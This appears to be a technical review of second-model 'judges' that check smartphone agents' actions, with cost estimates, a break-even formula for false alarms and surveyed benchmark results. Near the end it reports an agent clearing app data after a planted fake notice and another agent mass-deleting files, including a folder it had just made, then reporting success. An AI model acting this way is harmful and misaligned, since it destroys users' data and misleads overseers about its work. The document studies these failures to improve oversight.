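# Second-model checks on the actions of smartphone agents: what they add to task success and what they cost in calls and time

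## What is a phone agent, and where does a judge fit in?

A phone agent is a program in which a language model operates a smartphone through its screen, one action at a time. The user asks in ordinary language for something, such as setting an alarm or ordering a meal, and the program taps, swipes and types in the apps to do it. Because it uses the same screen as a person, it can operate apps that other software has no way to control, which include most phone apps. One large model, called the backbone model, makes the main decisions.

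Backbone models make mistakes, such as tapping the wrong button, skipping a field or stopping too early. Many designs therefore add a judge, a model call that assesses the agent's action or result. Papers also call it a critic, verifier, reflector or reflection agent. The judge may be the backbone model with different instructions, or a smaller and cheaper model. Its value depends on how many more tasks the agent completes because of it, and on the calls, money and time it uses on every task, including those the agent would have completed without it.

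### The agent's loop

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Agent-v3*, set out the loop in a form that fits nearly all phone agents. At step $t$ the model receives the task, the current screen $S_t$ and a history $H_t$ of earlier screens and actions. It then picks an action $a_t$ from a fixed menu (tap at a point, swipe, type text, go back and so on):

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S_t, H_t)$$

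Here $\pi$ is the model, treated as a rule that gives each available action a probability, and $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action according to those probabilities. The program translates the action into a command for the device, the phone carries it out, and the program captures the new screen, $S_{t+1}$. This cycle repeats until the model marks the task as done or the agent reaches its step limit.

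The model can receive the screen as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is Android's structured list of the elements on a screen and the operations each one allows. *SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven phone agents, some of which read only text, some only images and some both. The tree gives exact labels and positions, so the agent doesn't have to guess where a button is. Games and custom-drawn pages often have no usable tree, so there the agent depends on the image.

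*Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that users install as an ordinary Android app. In one test task, the agent had to choose an item on an order form, set the number of copies to three, turn on a switch, fill in two text fields and submit the order. The agent reads the form, taps the item and reads the screen again. It taps "+" beside the number of copies, reads the screen again and sees that the number has gone up by one. It continues until the form is complete, taps *Submit order*, reads whatever the app shows next and declares the task done. When the backbone model decided every step, the task took an average of 15.7 actions and about four minutes over three runs, including checks.

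### Three places for a judge

In one run, the agent left the counter at two copies, filled in the rest of the form and chose *Submit order*. Coati has a judge at that point. A check before the action receives the task, the current screen and the proposed action, and the phone does nothing until the verdict arrives. Coati's check asks a model whether the screenshot shows every value the task requires. The model replied that the form had two copies instead of three, so the program withheld the tap and passed the reason to the backbone model. The backbone model tapped "+" once more, and the order went out with the right number. Coati runs this check only before buttons whose labels signal a commitment, such as submit, send or pay, and it allows the tap if the check fails to run.

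Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) give a model the goal, the screenshot, the history and several candidate actions. The model scores the candidates in a single pass, and the agent carries out the best one. If a candidate is rejected, the agent doesn't need to propose another because it already has alternatives. With either kind of judge, the case for checking before the agent acts is clearest for irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting an account.

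A check after the action can use evidence of what the phone actually did, which no earlier check has. The judge compares the screens before and after, and is usually also given the agent's action and its expected effect. The comparison is needed because Android's acknowledgement of a command means only that the system accepted it; Ying and colleagues found list views that did not respond to their program's taps. Their judge returns one of five verdicts: success, failed, drifted (the agent has ended up somewhere that does not fit the task), unexpected or unknown. After a failure, the backbone model receives the verdict as feedback and plans again. After a drift, the agent tries to recover from the current page or gives up. After an unknown verdict, it looks at the screen again without assuming success.

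A judge of this kind might well have found nothing wrong with the order for two copies, because each tap had its intended effect and the mistake was a missing tap. The judge can also cause a mistake by rejecting a correct action (a false alarm). If it fails to detect that the counter has moved to three, the agent taps "+" again and orders four.

The completion check runs when the agent reports that the whole task is done. It is meant to catch false completions, tasks reported as done that are not, which Chen and colleagues count as premature termination. The judge receives the task and the final screen, and some designs add more. Coati includes the last result screen from every other app the agent used, since one screen seldom shows all the evidence for a task across several apps. If the judge finds that the result doesn't match the request, it gives the reason and the agent resumes work.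 If the check cannot run, Coati reports the task as unverified instead of complete. For the order with two copies, the judge could still catch the wrong number if the last screen shows it, but the shop would already have the order.

A judge's verdict doesn't change anything on the phone by itself, so its value depends largely on the feedback that comes with it. If the judge only rejects an action, the backbone model still has the same screen and information that misled it. If the judge also gives a reason, the model can use it to decide what to look for. Some judges also suggest the next step, which helps if the suggestion is right but introduces a new mistake if it is wrong.

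### Origins

*Mobile-Agent-v2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave the check after the action its familiar form. It divided the work among a planning agent that tracked progress, a decision agent that chose the actions and a reflection agent that judged them. The reflection agent received the user's instruction, notes from earlier screens, the action, and the screens before and after it, along with the text and icons that recognition tools had found on them. It judged each operation erroneous, ineffective or correct. An erroneous operation led to an unrelated page, such as the chat with contact B instead of contact A, and the program then went back to the previous page. An ineffective operation changed nothing, for example because the tap landed on blank space beside an icon. The program recorded only correct operations in the history, so that the decision agent would not follow its failed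 attempts.

Without the reflection agent, the success rate fell from 88.6% to 86.4% on basic instructions and from 61.4% to 54.5% on advanced ones. Each group had 44 instructions, so the drops amount to one task and three tasks, respectively. That is thin evidence for a design that many later agents adopted, and it comes from GPT-4V, which newer models have long since overtaken.

The reflection agent resembles "LLM-as-a-judge", a method of evaluating chatbots in which a language model grades another model's answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Unlike a chatbot judge, which grades a finished text, a judge in a phone agent affects what the agent does next, and it has to work from screens that may not show the information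 it needs.

### Tokens, round trips and waiting

Language models read and write in tokens, fragments of text about as long as a short word. Screenshots also turn into tokens before the model processes them. Providers usually charge by the token. A round trip is one request to a model and the wait for its reply. *AutoDroid-V2* (2024) describes two phases in the model's part of that wait, prefill, when it processes the prompt, and decoding, when it generates the output.

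A judge's output is typically short, perhaps a verdict and a sentence, but its input is much longer and includes the task, some history and one or two screenshots. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two desktop-computer agents and found that prefill, the processing of the prompt before any output, took most of the time in planning, judging and reflection calls. Each prompt carried the history of all earlier steps, so a step late in a task could take three times as long as one at the start. Ye and colleagues limit this growth by keeping only the latest one to three screenshots and a short written conclusion for each earlier step.

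The calls also run in sequence. A check before an action must finish before the agent can act. A check after an action can't start until the new screen appears, and the agent normally waits for the verdict before choosing its next action. For an order that takes 16 actions, judging every action therefore adds 16 round trips, while a completion check adds one if it accepts at the first attempt. *SkillDroid* (2026) reports that round trips take up most of the time in agents that call a model at every step. Abhyankar and colleagues attributed 22.5% of one desktop agent's task time to judging and 33.6% of another's to reflection.

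Those desktop agents ran on models from spring 2025, and newer models answer faster. *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python* (2026), an August demonstration, presents that model as fast enough to end the wait of several seconds between taps. A faster model shortens every call, including the judge's, but the judge still adds calls. A design can avoid the extra call by combining the check with one it has to make anyway. Coati does this on the simple steps it gives to a fast selection model, where a single request judges the last action and picks the next.

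### AndroidWorld and its step budget

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test for phone agents. It has 116 task templates in 20 Android apps for calendars, notes, recipes, expenses and other everyday purposes. Each template has blanks for details such as names, dates and amounts, which a random seed fills in, so one template yields many versions of a task. The tasks run on an emulated phone, and the test resets the clock and prepares the contents of the apps before each one.

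AndroidWorld scores most tasks by the final state of the apps, whether or not the agent reports success. If the task is to send a text message, the test checks the phone's message database for an entry with the right number and words. If the task is to answer a question, it compares the agent's answer with the expected one. When stored data are impractical to inspect, it checks elements on the screen. Tasks that combine two goals can earn half a point. AndroidWorld is well suited to testing judges because no language model takes part in the scoring, so a lenient judge inside the agent cannot raise the score by approving the agent's work.

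It is less suited to measuring harm. In the published outline of the message task, the test checks only for the correct message, so an agent that first texted the wrong person would apparently still pass. The apps need no login and keep their data on the device, so nobody loses money when an agent makes a mistake.

Each task also has a step budget, the largest number of actions the agent may take. The budget is typically about twice the number human annotators needed. It is 12 steps for recording an audio clip and 20 for recording one and saving it under a given name. Only actions count, so a judge can make any number of model calls without using up the budget. If a false alarm makes the agent go back or try again, those extra actions count, and near the limit they can turn a success into a failure. Not all researchers use the official budget. Ying and colleagues note that the released versions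 of rival agents plan for up to roughly 120 steps, and that under the official budget most of those agents' failures came from running out of steps. Success rates obtained under different budgets are hardly comparable.

In 2024, the best agent that Rawles and colleagues tested completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80.0% for humans. By October 2026, the top seven entries on the public leaderboard scored between 97.4% and 100%, so a judge could add almost nothing to their results. A judge has more room to help under stricter conditions. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as its backbone model and the official budget, Coati averaged 86.5% over three trials, which ranged from 82.8% to 89.7%. Because trials of the same agent differed by about seven points, a gain of two or three points in a single trial is hard to trust.

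### When "no judge" already includes a check

Many comparisons start from M3A, the agent that Rawles and colleagues built to accompany AndroidWorld. It is still used as the official baseline, and *PhoneCLI* (2026) ran it on Qwen3.7-Plus, a recent model. At each step, the model reads the screen and produces an action with its reasoning. After the phone carries out the action, a summary call gives the model the action, the reasoning and the screens before and after. The model then summarizes what the action was meant to do, whether it succeeded, why it may have failed and what to do next. This summary becomes part of the history used to choose later actions.

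That is very close to a check after the action, although M3A has no separate judge and nothing in it formally rejects a step. With GPT-4 Turbo, the full agent completed 30.6% of the tasks, and a simpler version without the summary completed 19.8%. The simpler version also lacked the written guidelines for operating the phone, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the summary.

Because M3A already uses its second call to assess its own actions, comparing it with and without a judge probably shows a smaller benefit than the same comparison would for an agent that only acts. The relative increase in calls is also smaller. One judge call per action raises M3A's calls by half, from two to three, but doubles them for an agent that makes a single call per action.

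## How accurate must a judge be before it helps?

A judge that never erred could only help, but real judges raise false alarms. A short calculation shows how many they can raise before they stop helping, and that number depends heavily on how good the agent already is.

### A simple model

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and the agent must get every one right. Without a judge, it is right at each step with probability $p$, so it completes the task with probability $p^n$. Now suppose a judge checks each action before the phone carries it out, rejecting a share $r$ of the wrong actions and a share $f$ of the right ones. After a rejection, the agent tries once more. The second action is right with probability $q$, and the phone carries it out without another check.

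A step can now end well in three ways. The agent proposes a right action and the judge accepts it, with probability $p(1-f)$. Or the judge rejects a right action and the second attempt is right too, with probability $pfq$. Or the judge catches a wrong action and the second attempt is right, with probability $(1-p)rq$. The accuracy per step becomes

$$p' = p(1-f) + [\,pf + (1-p)r\,]\,q$$

The judge helps only if $p'$ is larger than $p$, which simplifies to

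$$(1-p)\,r\,q > p\,f\,(1-q)$$

The left side is the share of steps the judge corrects, and the right side is the share it changes from right to wrong.

Take a task of 13 steps and a judge that catches 70% of wrong actions and rejects 5% of right ones, with second attempts that succeed 70% of the time. The same judge has opposite effects on two agents:

| Agent's accuracy per step | With the judge | Task success without the judge | Task success with the judge | Break-even false-alarm rate |
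|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.0% | 51% | 59% | 8.6% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 88% | 77% | 1.6% |

The judge helps the weaker agent but harms the stronger one because the stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for the judge to catch. In 1,000 actions, the weaker agent makes 50 mistakes. The judge catches 35 of them, and the agent repairs about 25. The judge also rejects about 48 correct actions, and the agent then gets 14 of those wrong, so it ends up with about 11 fewer mistakes. The stronger agent makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 actions and repairs about 5 with the judge's help. But the judge also rejects about 50 of its 990 correct actions, and the agent then gets 15 of those wrong, so it ends up with about 10 more mistakes.

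The last column of the table is the false-alarm rate at which gains and losses cancel, with everything else unchanged:

$$f^{*} = \frac{(1-p)\,r\,q}{p\,(1-q)}$$

The same condition can be written as $v > 1-q$, where $v$ is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified. If second attempts succeed 70% of the time, more than 30% of the rejections must be justified. For the weaker agent 42% are, and for the stronger one only 12%. This form doesn't require an estimate of the agent's own accuracy, only a log of rejections and someone to mark which were justified.

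One comparison on phones fits the prediction well. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing judging methods with two agents on AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 44.2% of the tasks alone; four of the methods raised that figure and one left it unchanged. Gemini-3-Flash completed 58.0% alone, and all five methods lowered it. GUI-Critic-R1, a judge trained for phone screens, raised the weaker agent's score by 5.1 points and lowered the stronger agent's by 4.4. Those changes amount to only seven and six tasks, so no single result is strong evidence, but the pattern across the five methods is less likely to be due to chance. The paper's own new judge raised both agents' scores, to 51.5% and 61.6%, so a strong agent can still benefit from a judge that is good enough.

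### Relaxing the assumptions

In the model, errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but in practice they cluster in hard tasks. Suppose the agent is 99% accurate per step on half of the tasks and 91% accurate on the other half, for the same 95% average. The judge from the example then raises overall success from 59% to 61%, a gain of two points instead of eight. Success rises from 29% to 45% on the hard tasks but falls from 88% to 77% on the easy ones. Calculations based on the agent's average accuracy can therefore overstate a judge's benefit, and a judge that runs only on the difficult steps could do better than one that runs on every step.

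The assumption that an error is final is less accurate. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) took AndroidWorld runs that contained a mistake, restored the phone to the moment just before or just after the first error, and had other agents continue from there. On their larger set of 312 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 62.2% from before the error and 58.3% from after it. Gemini Flash 3.8 did no worse after the error (58.3% before, 61.5% after), while GUI-Owl-7B, a small model specialized in operating screens, fell from 40.4% to 27.2%. The set includes only errors from which recovery was possible, so it leaves out mistakes such as a sent message or completed payment that could not be undone. For recoverable errors, the difference between the two completion rates roughly measures how much catching an error helps, because a judge that rejects a wrong action leaves the agent at the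 point just before the error.

In the model, an agent's ability to recover from mistakes makes the judge's effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. If the agent later repairs half of all wrong actions, with or without a judge, the weaker agent's gain shrinks from eight points to five and the stronger agent's loss from eleven to six. The break-even false-alarm rate stays the same unless the judge mainly catches mistakes that the agent would have noticed anyway, which is plausible for obvious errors such as opening the wrong app.

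Timing also matters, because late detection leaves more to undo. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on desktop computers and varied how many steps passed between the error and the agent taking over. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the error and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. On phones, Lim and colleagues found that going back to before the error added 8.8 points when the error came in the first three steps of a run, but 3.4 points when it came after seven or more steps.

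Finally, the model uses one value of $q$ for every second attempt. It's more realistic to separate $q_w$, the chance of success after a justified rejection, from $q_r$, the chance after a false alarm. The judge then helps only if

$$(1-p)\,r\,q_w > p\,f\,(1-q_r)$$

A step the agent has already failed is likely to be hard, so $q_w$ is probably well below $p$. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification? (2026)* supports this with evidence from ten agents that work through typed commands and check their own results. About 93% of the errors their checks reported were real, but the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Across the ten models, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98.

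The more readily an agent follows the judge's explanations, the more damage a false alarm does. Suppose the 99% agent repairs half of its real mistakes. If it returns to its correct action after nine out of ten false alarms, it can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. If it does so after only half of them, the limit drops to 0.7%.

The same inequality applies to a check after the action, but a false alarm now makes the agent repeat or undo an action that already worked. Whether the agent notices in time determines $q_r$.

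### How accurate are judges of single steps?

A judge's catch rate is informative only when compared with how often the judge flags correct runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support agent, inserted one fault at a time into correct runs, and asked several models to find the faulty runs. A judge built on a model with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones. Mohammadi therefore uses a measure called paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share it flags among the clean runs from which they came. This judge scored slightly below zero.

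A larger model, told to check each step, flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, more than twice the break-even rate for the 99% agent, so this result doesn't show that it would help a strong agent. Lowering that upper limit to 1.6% would take more than 220 clean runs without a false alarm.

Phone actions seem to be harder to judge. For *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 738 actions that a small model had proposed on phones, websites and desktops, and had people mark each as right or wrong. On the phone actions, the judges they tested were between 50% and 71% accurate, while guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-5 reached 69.2% and their own trained judge 70.8%. If a judge with 71% accuracy erred equally often on right and wrong actions, it would reject 29% of the right ones. Under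 the assumptions of the worked example, it would help only agents that are less than about 85% accurate per step, and an agent at 85% completes roughly one 13-step task in eight. Newer models are probably better judges, but they are also better agents, and a more accurate agent can tolerate fewer false alarms.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures the formula needs, though for desktop tasks. Human annotators marked key steps as good or bad, and the results give each judge's false-alarm rate and catch rate. The last column below applies the formula to these rates, with $q$ at 70%.

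| Judge | False alarms | Errors caught | Overall accuracy | Helps agents below this accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, first prompt | 7.7% | 61.6% | 77.7% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5, second prompt | 35.2% | 86.0% | 74.9% | 85.1% |
| Shang and colleagues, full method | 11.5% | 73.2% | 81.2% | 93.7% |
| Shang and colleagues, without dividing the run | 1.6% | 50.0% | 75.4% | 98.6% |

The two GPT-5 rows differ only in the prompt, and their overall accuracy is nearly the same, but one prompt produces more than four times as many false alarms as the other. The full method of Shang and colleagues divides a run into subgoals and judges each action within its subgoal. It has the best overall accuracy, but a simplified version that treats the whole run as one group suits a strong agent far better, because it rarely rejects a correct action. The percentages imply that the simplified version rejected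 three of about 180 correct actions, so its false-alarm rate is uncertain. Both versions also read the finished run, including what happened after each action, so they have more information than a judge that has to answer while the agent waits.

The key steps were selected, and nearly as many were bad as good. On a second test, where people had labeled every step, the full method caught 57% of the errors, and 31% of its rejections were justified. By the rule $v > 1-q$, the agent would have to succeed on more than 69% of its second attempts for this judge to help. A competing method on the same model caught 31% of the errors, but 44% of its rejections were justified, so the agent would have to succeed on more than 56% of its second attempts.

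High agreement with people can also make a judge look more useful than it is. Bu and colleagues report that their step-level judges agreed with human annotators on 88.7% of plan verdicts and 90.6% of execution verdicts. If an agent gets nine steps in ten right, a judge that accepted every step would reach 90% agreement.

Shang and colleagues sorted by cause the 65 errors that their single-step judge made on the key steps. The largest group, 27, came from missing knowledge of the application, such as treating the password manager as the place to change cookie settings. In 15 cases the judge misread the screen, such as taking the earlier of two dates for the later. In 12 it overlooked a condition in the task, such as a requirement that an item be on sale. The remaining 11 came from crediting a subgoal that did not serve the task. A sharper screenshot would help with some of the misreadings,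 but not with the errors caused by missing knowledge of the application.

Some errors aren't visible when the judge has to decide. Bu and colleagues had annotators go through 300 failed desktop runs and mark the earliest step at which each mistake could be recognized. Many became recognizable only several steps after the action that caused them. For example, a tap on the wrong one of two similar menu entries can look sensible until the expected option fails to appear. This limits the share of errors that any judge looking at a single step can catch.

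Training doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because a judge can evidently learn to recognize artificial mistakes without learning much about the ones agents make. Lim and colleagues tested judges trained on UI-Genie, a dataset in which the wrong actions are deliberately corrupted versions of right ones. The better of the two main versions picked the better action in 91.5% of pairs from that dataset. On 100 pairs of next steps from real AndroidWorld runs, most of them taken after an actual error, it was right 52 times. To determine the correct answer for each pair, twelve agents continued from both actions and the researchers counted how many completed the task, so the answer did not depend on another model's opinion.

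### How accurate are judges of whole runs?

Judging a whole run is easier in one respect, because the evidence is complete. The most thorough comparison of such judges is *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026). They collected 931 runs by four phone agents on 289 tasks from six tests, including AndroidWorld, and people labeled each run a success or a failure. They then built 30 judges by pairing each of six methods of presenting a run with each of five models. Five of the methods came from existing tests, and the sixth was a plain baseline that shows the model the task, the list of actions and up to 48 small screenshots.

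Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The published figures also yield false-alarm and catch rates, which here refer to whole runs:

| Method and model | Accuracy | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 3.7% | 84.7% |
| Baseline, GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| SPA-Bench method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 1.8% | 59.8% |
| A3 method with subgoals, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.0% | 17.9% | 77.7% |
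| A3 method with last screen only, GPT-5-mini | 76.4% | 38.1% | 92.7% |

The two judges with 80% accuracy would behave differently in an agent. One almost never sends back a completed task but misses four in ten failures, while the other catches more failures but sends back more than one in six completed tasks.

A completion check gives one verdict per task, so its false alarms don't accumulate over 13 steps, and these rates don't belong in the formula for single steps. The inequality still holds if $p$ stands for the share of tasks the agent has completed when the check runs. For the agent with 88% success, if half of all second attempts succeed, a check that catches 85% of failures breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 12%. The best judges in the comparison are well below that. A judge of every step needs a false-alarm rate several times lower, and the available judges of single steps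 are less accurate.

In 25 comparisons with the more elaborate existing methods on the same model, the plain baseline was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. The number of screenshots mattered more than the complexity of the method. When the baseline with GPT-5-mini saw only the final screen, its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.8%, and it rejected 17.9% of successful runs instead of 4.9%. Agents whose completion check sees only the last screen may have the same problem.

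The human labels limit how finely one can rank the best judges. Two annotators agreed on 88.4% of the runs before they discussed their differences. AndroidWorld's own programmed check matched the final human labels on 94.6% of the AndroidWorld runs, and it marked as failures about one in eight of the runs that people considered successful. The judges' verdicts also varied when Wang and colleagues ran the baseline three times on the same 100 runs, changing on six of them with GPT-5-mini and on four with Gemini. The judges reported high confidence in at least 95% of their verdicts, so their confidence did not show which verdicts were unreliable.

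The run-level judge that is most accurate on one set of tasks tends to be close to the best on others. Wang and colleagues chose the most accurate of the 30 judges on five tests and tried it on the sixth, repeating this for each test. The chosen judge was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge on the sixth test, and never more than 4.5 points less accurate. Moving a judging method to another model is riskier. The accuracy of the SPA-Bench method ranged from 80.1% to 90.6% depending on the model. Moving a trained judge to another kind of device is also riskier. WebJudge-7B, which was trained on runs in web browsers, reached 76.3% accuracy on the phone runs, less than any of the 30 judges.

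### What run-level judges get wrong

Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged. They did this separately for two models and sorted the errors into seven kinds.

| Kind of error | Typical case | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Successful runs rejected* | | | |
| Fixing on the last screen | The agent created the folder, then moved to another page | 12 | 1 |
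| Unfamiliar form of success | The task was to open a new chat; the judge expected a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible change | Songs joined a queue that the agent never opened | 7 | 1 |
| Missing confirmation | No screen showed that the account was now private | 2 | 1 |
| *Failed runs accepted* | | | |
| Overlooked condition | The agent chose a parking lot, but not the nearest | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The agent wrote a note and did not save it | 5 | 27 |
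| Superficial match | The screen resembled the right one | 8 | 17 |

GPT-5-mini's errors were mostly wrong rejections (30 of 48), and Qwen's were mostly wrong acceptances (71 of 78). As a completion check, GPT-5-mini would more often send an agent back to a finished task, while Qwen would leave more false completions in place. Simply showing the judge more of the run would fix several of the wrong rejections. Errors about the invisible changes are harder to fix because no screenshot in the run contains the evidence, so the agent would have to open the queue to check.

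*AutoEval* (Sun, Hua and Xia, 2025) handles partial completion by using one model to split the task into a list of conditions, such as "the search page is visible" or "the search field contains this text". A second model describes each screenshot in words, and a third compares the description with the conditions not yet met. To keep the results consistent, a program then counts a condition about an element on a page as met only if the page itself has appeared. The best version matched human verdicts 94.35% of the time and cost about two cents per run.

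That figure is higher than the 90.9% above, but it measures accuracy on single conditions. If a task has five conditions and the errors are independent, the judge gets all five right about 75% of the time. The automatic lists also covered only about 93% of the conditions people had written down, and the judge cannot check a condition that isn't on its list. Sun and colleagues trace the remaining errors to two causes. Sometimes the description left out something important, such as a sort button that was visible on the screen. In other cases the description was complete, but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

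### When judge and agent make the same mistake

The catch rate in the formula applies to the particular agent's mistakes, and a general test may overstate it. If the judge and agent run on the same model, or on models with similar training, they are probably unfamiliar with the same apps and confuse the same icons. They also get the same screenshot, so both can miss the same small details or be misled by the same text. The judge's input often includes the agent's explanation of its action, too. Lee and colleagues describe judges that approve a tap because its stated purpose makes sense, although the coordinates miss the button. Their own judge gets a screenshot with the exact point of the tap marked, and they hid the agent's explanation in 30% of its training examples so that it would learn to use the screenshot.

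The break-even false-alarm rate is proportional to the catch rate. If the judge misses half of the errors it would otherwise catch because it makes the same mistakes as the agent, the break-even rate for the 99% agent falls from 1.6% to 0.8%.

Research outside phone agents supports the worry, with a qualification. *Verification Mirage (2026)* gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images, some their own and some from other models, without saying whose they were. After allowing for lenient judges and for errors that fooled everyone, the models were still more likely to accept their own. *Hard2Verify (2025)* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in mathematical solutions when the solutions were its own. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so part of the difficulty was that stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. *How LLMs Detect and Correct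 Their Own Errors (2026)* likewise concludes that whether a model accepts a wrong answer depends on how plausible the answer looks to it, not merely on whether it produced the answer. This distinction matters little for a phone agent, because what looks plausible to the backbone model when it acts will tend to look plausible when it judges.

The direct test on phones is more reassuring. Wang and colleagues checked whether two of their judge models were more lenient toward failed runs by agents from the same model family. Qwen was 8.8 points stricter toward its own family, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference across the six methods. With the baseline method alone, GPT-5-mini appeared 11 points more lenient toward its own family, but that estimate rests on only 56 failed runs, and the low end of its margin of error is close to zero.

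Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors, however. Nearly all methods accepted the same 18 failed runs with GPT-5-mini, and nearly all also accepted 17 of those runs with Qwen. The five agent models that Lim and colleagues tested on the 100 pairs of next steps also shared many errors. The best model ranked 60 pairs correctly, and at least one of the five was right on 82, which Lim and colleagues take as a sign that the models complement one another. But all five were wrong on the other 18, whereas five models with 60% accuracy and unrelated errors would all be wrong on fewer than two. Some situations are hard for every current model. A second opinion helps least in those situations, which are also where a strong agent still makes mistakes.

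## Does judging an action before it is carried out help?

Models trained to judge actions before they are carried out have raised the success rates of weak phone agents by two to ten percentage points. General models that were only prompted to judge have mostly made little difference or done harm. For stronger agents, the only evidence of a gain comes from one judge, with which the agent completed five more tasks out of 138.

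### Propose, judge, try again

The phone sits idle while the judge evaluates each proposed action. If the judge rejects an action, the backbone model receives the reason, and often a suggested alternative, and proposes again. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that had to rename an audio recording but was about to tap the delete button. The paper's judge, GUI-Critic-R1, rejected the tap before it was carried out.

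Unlike a check after the action, a check beforehand can reject a proposal while the phone is still unchanged, so the agent has nothing to undo. On AndroidWorld, a rejected proposal also doesn't count toward the step budget, whereas an action already carried out does.

Designs differ in how many times the agent may try again. GUI-Critic-R1 sends the agent back for one new decision, while OS-Oracle, Wu and colleagues' judge, allows up to three. After the third retry, the phone carries out the action even if the judge would still object, so an agent that keeps proposing the same wrong payment will end up making that payment.

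Extra attempts help if they differ from one another. In the earlier worked example, 70% of second attempts were right. If that judge allowed three new attempts and checked each one, 87% of rejected steps would end with a right action, assuming each attempt is independent of the last. However, *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that phone agents are often overconfident, giving most of the probability to a single action, so asking again tends to produce the same proposal. Having such agents reconsider a proposal brought limited gains. Predictions of what each action would do were more useful when the agent received them before choosing.

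### Predicting what a tap will do

A judge that runs before the action has to predict what the action will do. The prompt for GUI-Critic-R1 tells the model to describe the current screen, predict the most likely result of the action, and then decide whether the action is right. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) argues that this prediction can be as hard as choosing the action. If a model could reliably predict where each button leads, it would make few mistakes for a judge to catch.

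Xu and colleagues measured how well models predict the next phone screen, using a Gemini model to rate the predictions from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 2.6 for accuracy when they described the whole next screen, and 3.6 and 3.7 when they described only what would change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.1 on the second task. The three models scored lower for completeness, between 2.9 and 3.5. An 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained for this purpose did slightly better than all three. General models can thus predict fairly well what a tap will change, but they leave out details that a judge may need.

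Some outcomes are impossible to predict from the screen. In an example from *MobileWorldBench* (2025), a model can predict that scrolling through a news app will bring up more articles, but not which ones. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) points out that existing predictors receive the current screen and the action, but the effect can depend on something the screen doesn't show. For example, the Back button leads to different places depending on how the agent reached the page.

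A judge doesn't need a picture of the next screen, however. Yu and colleagues found that models trained to draw one sometimes just reproduce the current screen, even when the real next screen is very different. Their own model instead predicts a compact numerical summary of the next screen and is trained to make that summary differ from the current screen's.

Wanyan and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge either before or after the action, with nearly identical prompts, and agents did slightly better when the judge could see the resulting screen. The first agent completed 22.4% of AndroidWorld's tasks with the check before the action, the same as without a judge, and 25.0% with the check after it. A second agent completed 24.0% and 26.4%, respectively. Each difference amounts to only about three tasks. Bu and colleagues compared two judges with human annotators and found agreement rates only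 1.9 points apart, which is within the margin of error for 200 steps, and the judges answered somewhat different questions. *VisCritic* (2026), which can check at either point, recommends checking after the action by default because that needs no prediction.

### Irreversible actions

The main argument for checking an action before it is carried out is that a check after a payment, for example, can only report that the money has gone. Agents do make mistakes that a later check would catch too late. In *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), a phone agent running on GPT-4o saw a false notice that an app was corrupted and cleared the app's data without asking the user. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which doesn't use phones, Gemini 3 Flash carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation. It also deleted an archive folder it had just created, and then reported success.

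To stop an irreversible action, the judge has to recognize the step that makes it final. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a money transfer. The agent reads the right recipient's number in a chat at step 2, selects someone else at step 6, taps *Send* at step 8 and taps *Confirm* at step 9. In this app, *Send* only opens a confirmation page, but in another app it might transfer the money, and a small model often can't tell which. The judge also has to remember the number from step 2, which is no longer on the screen.

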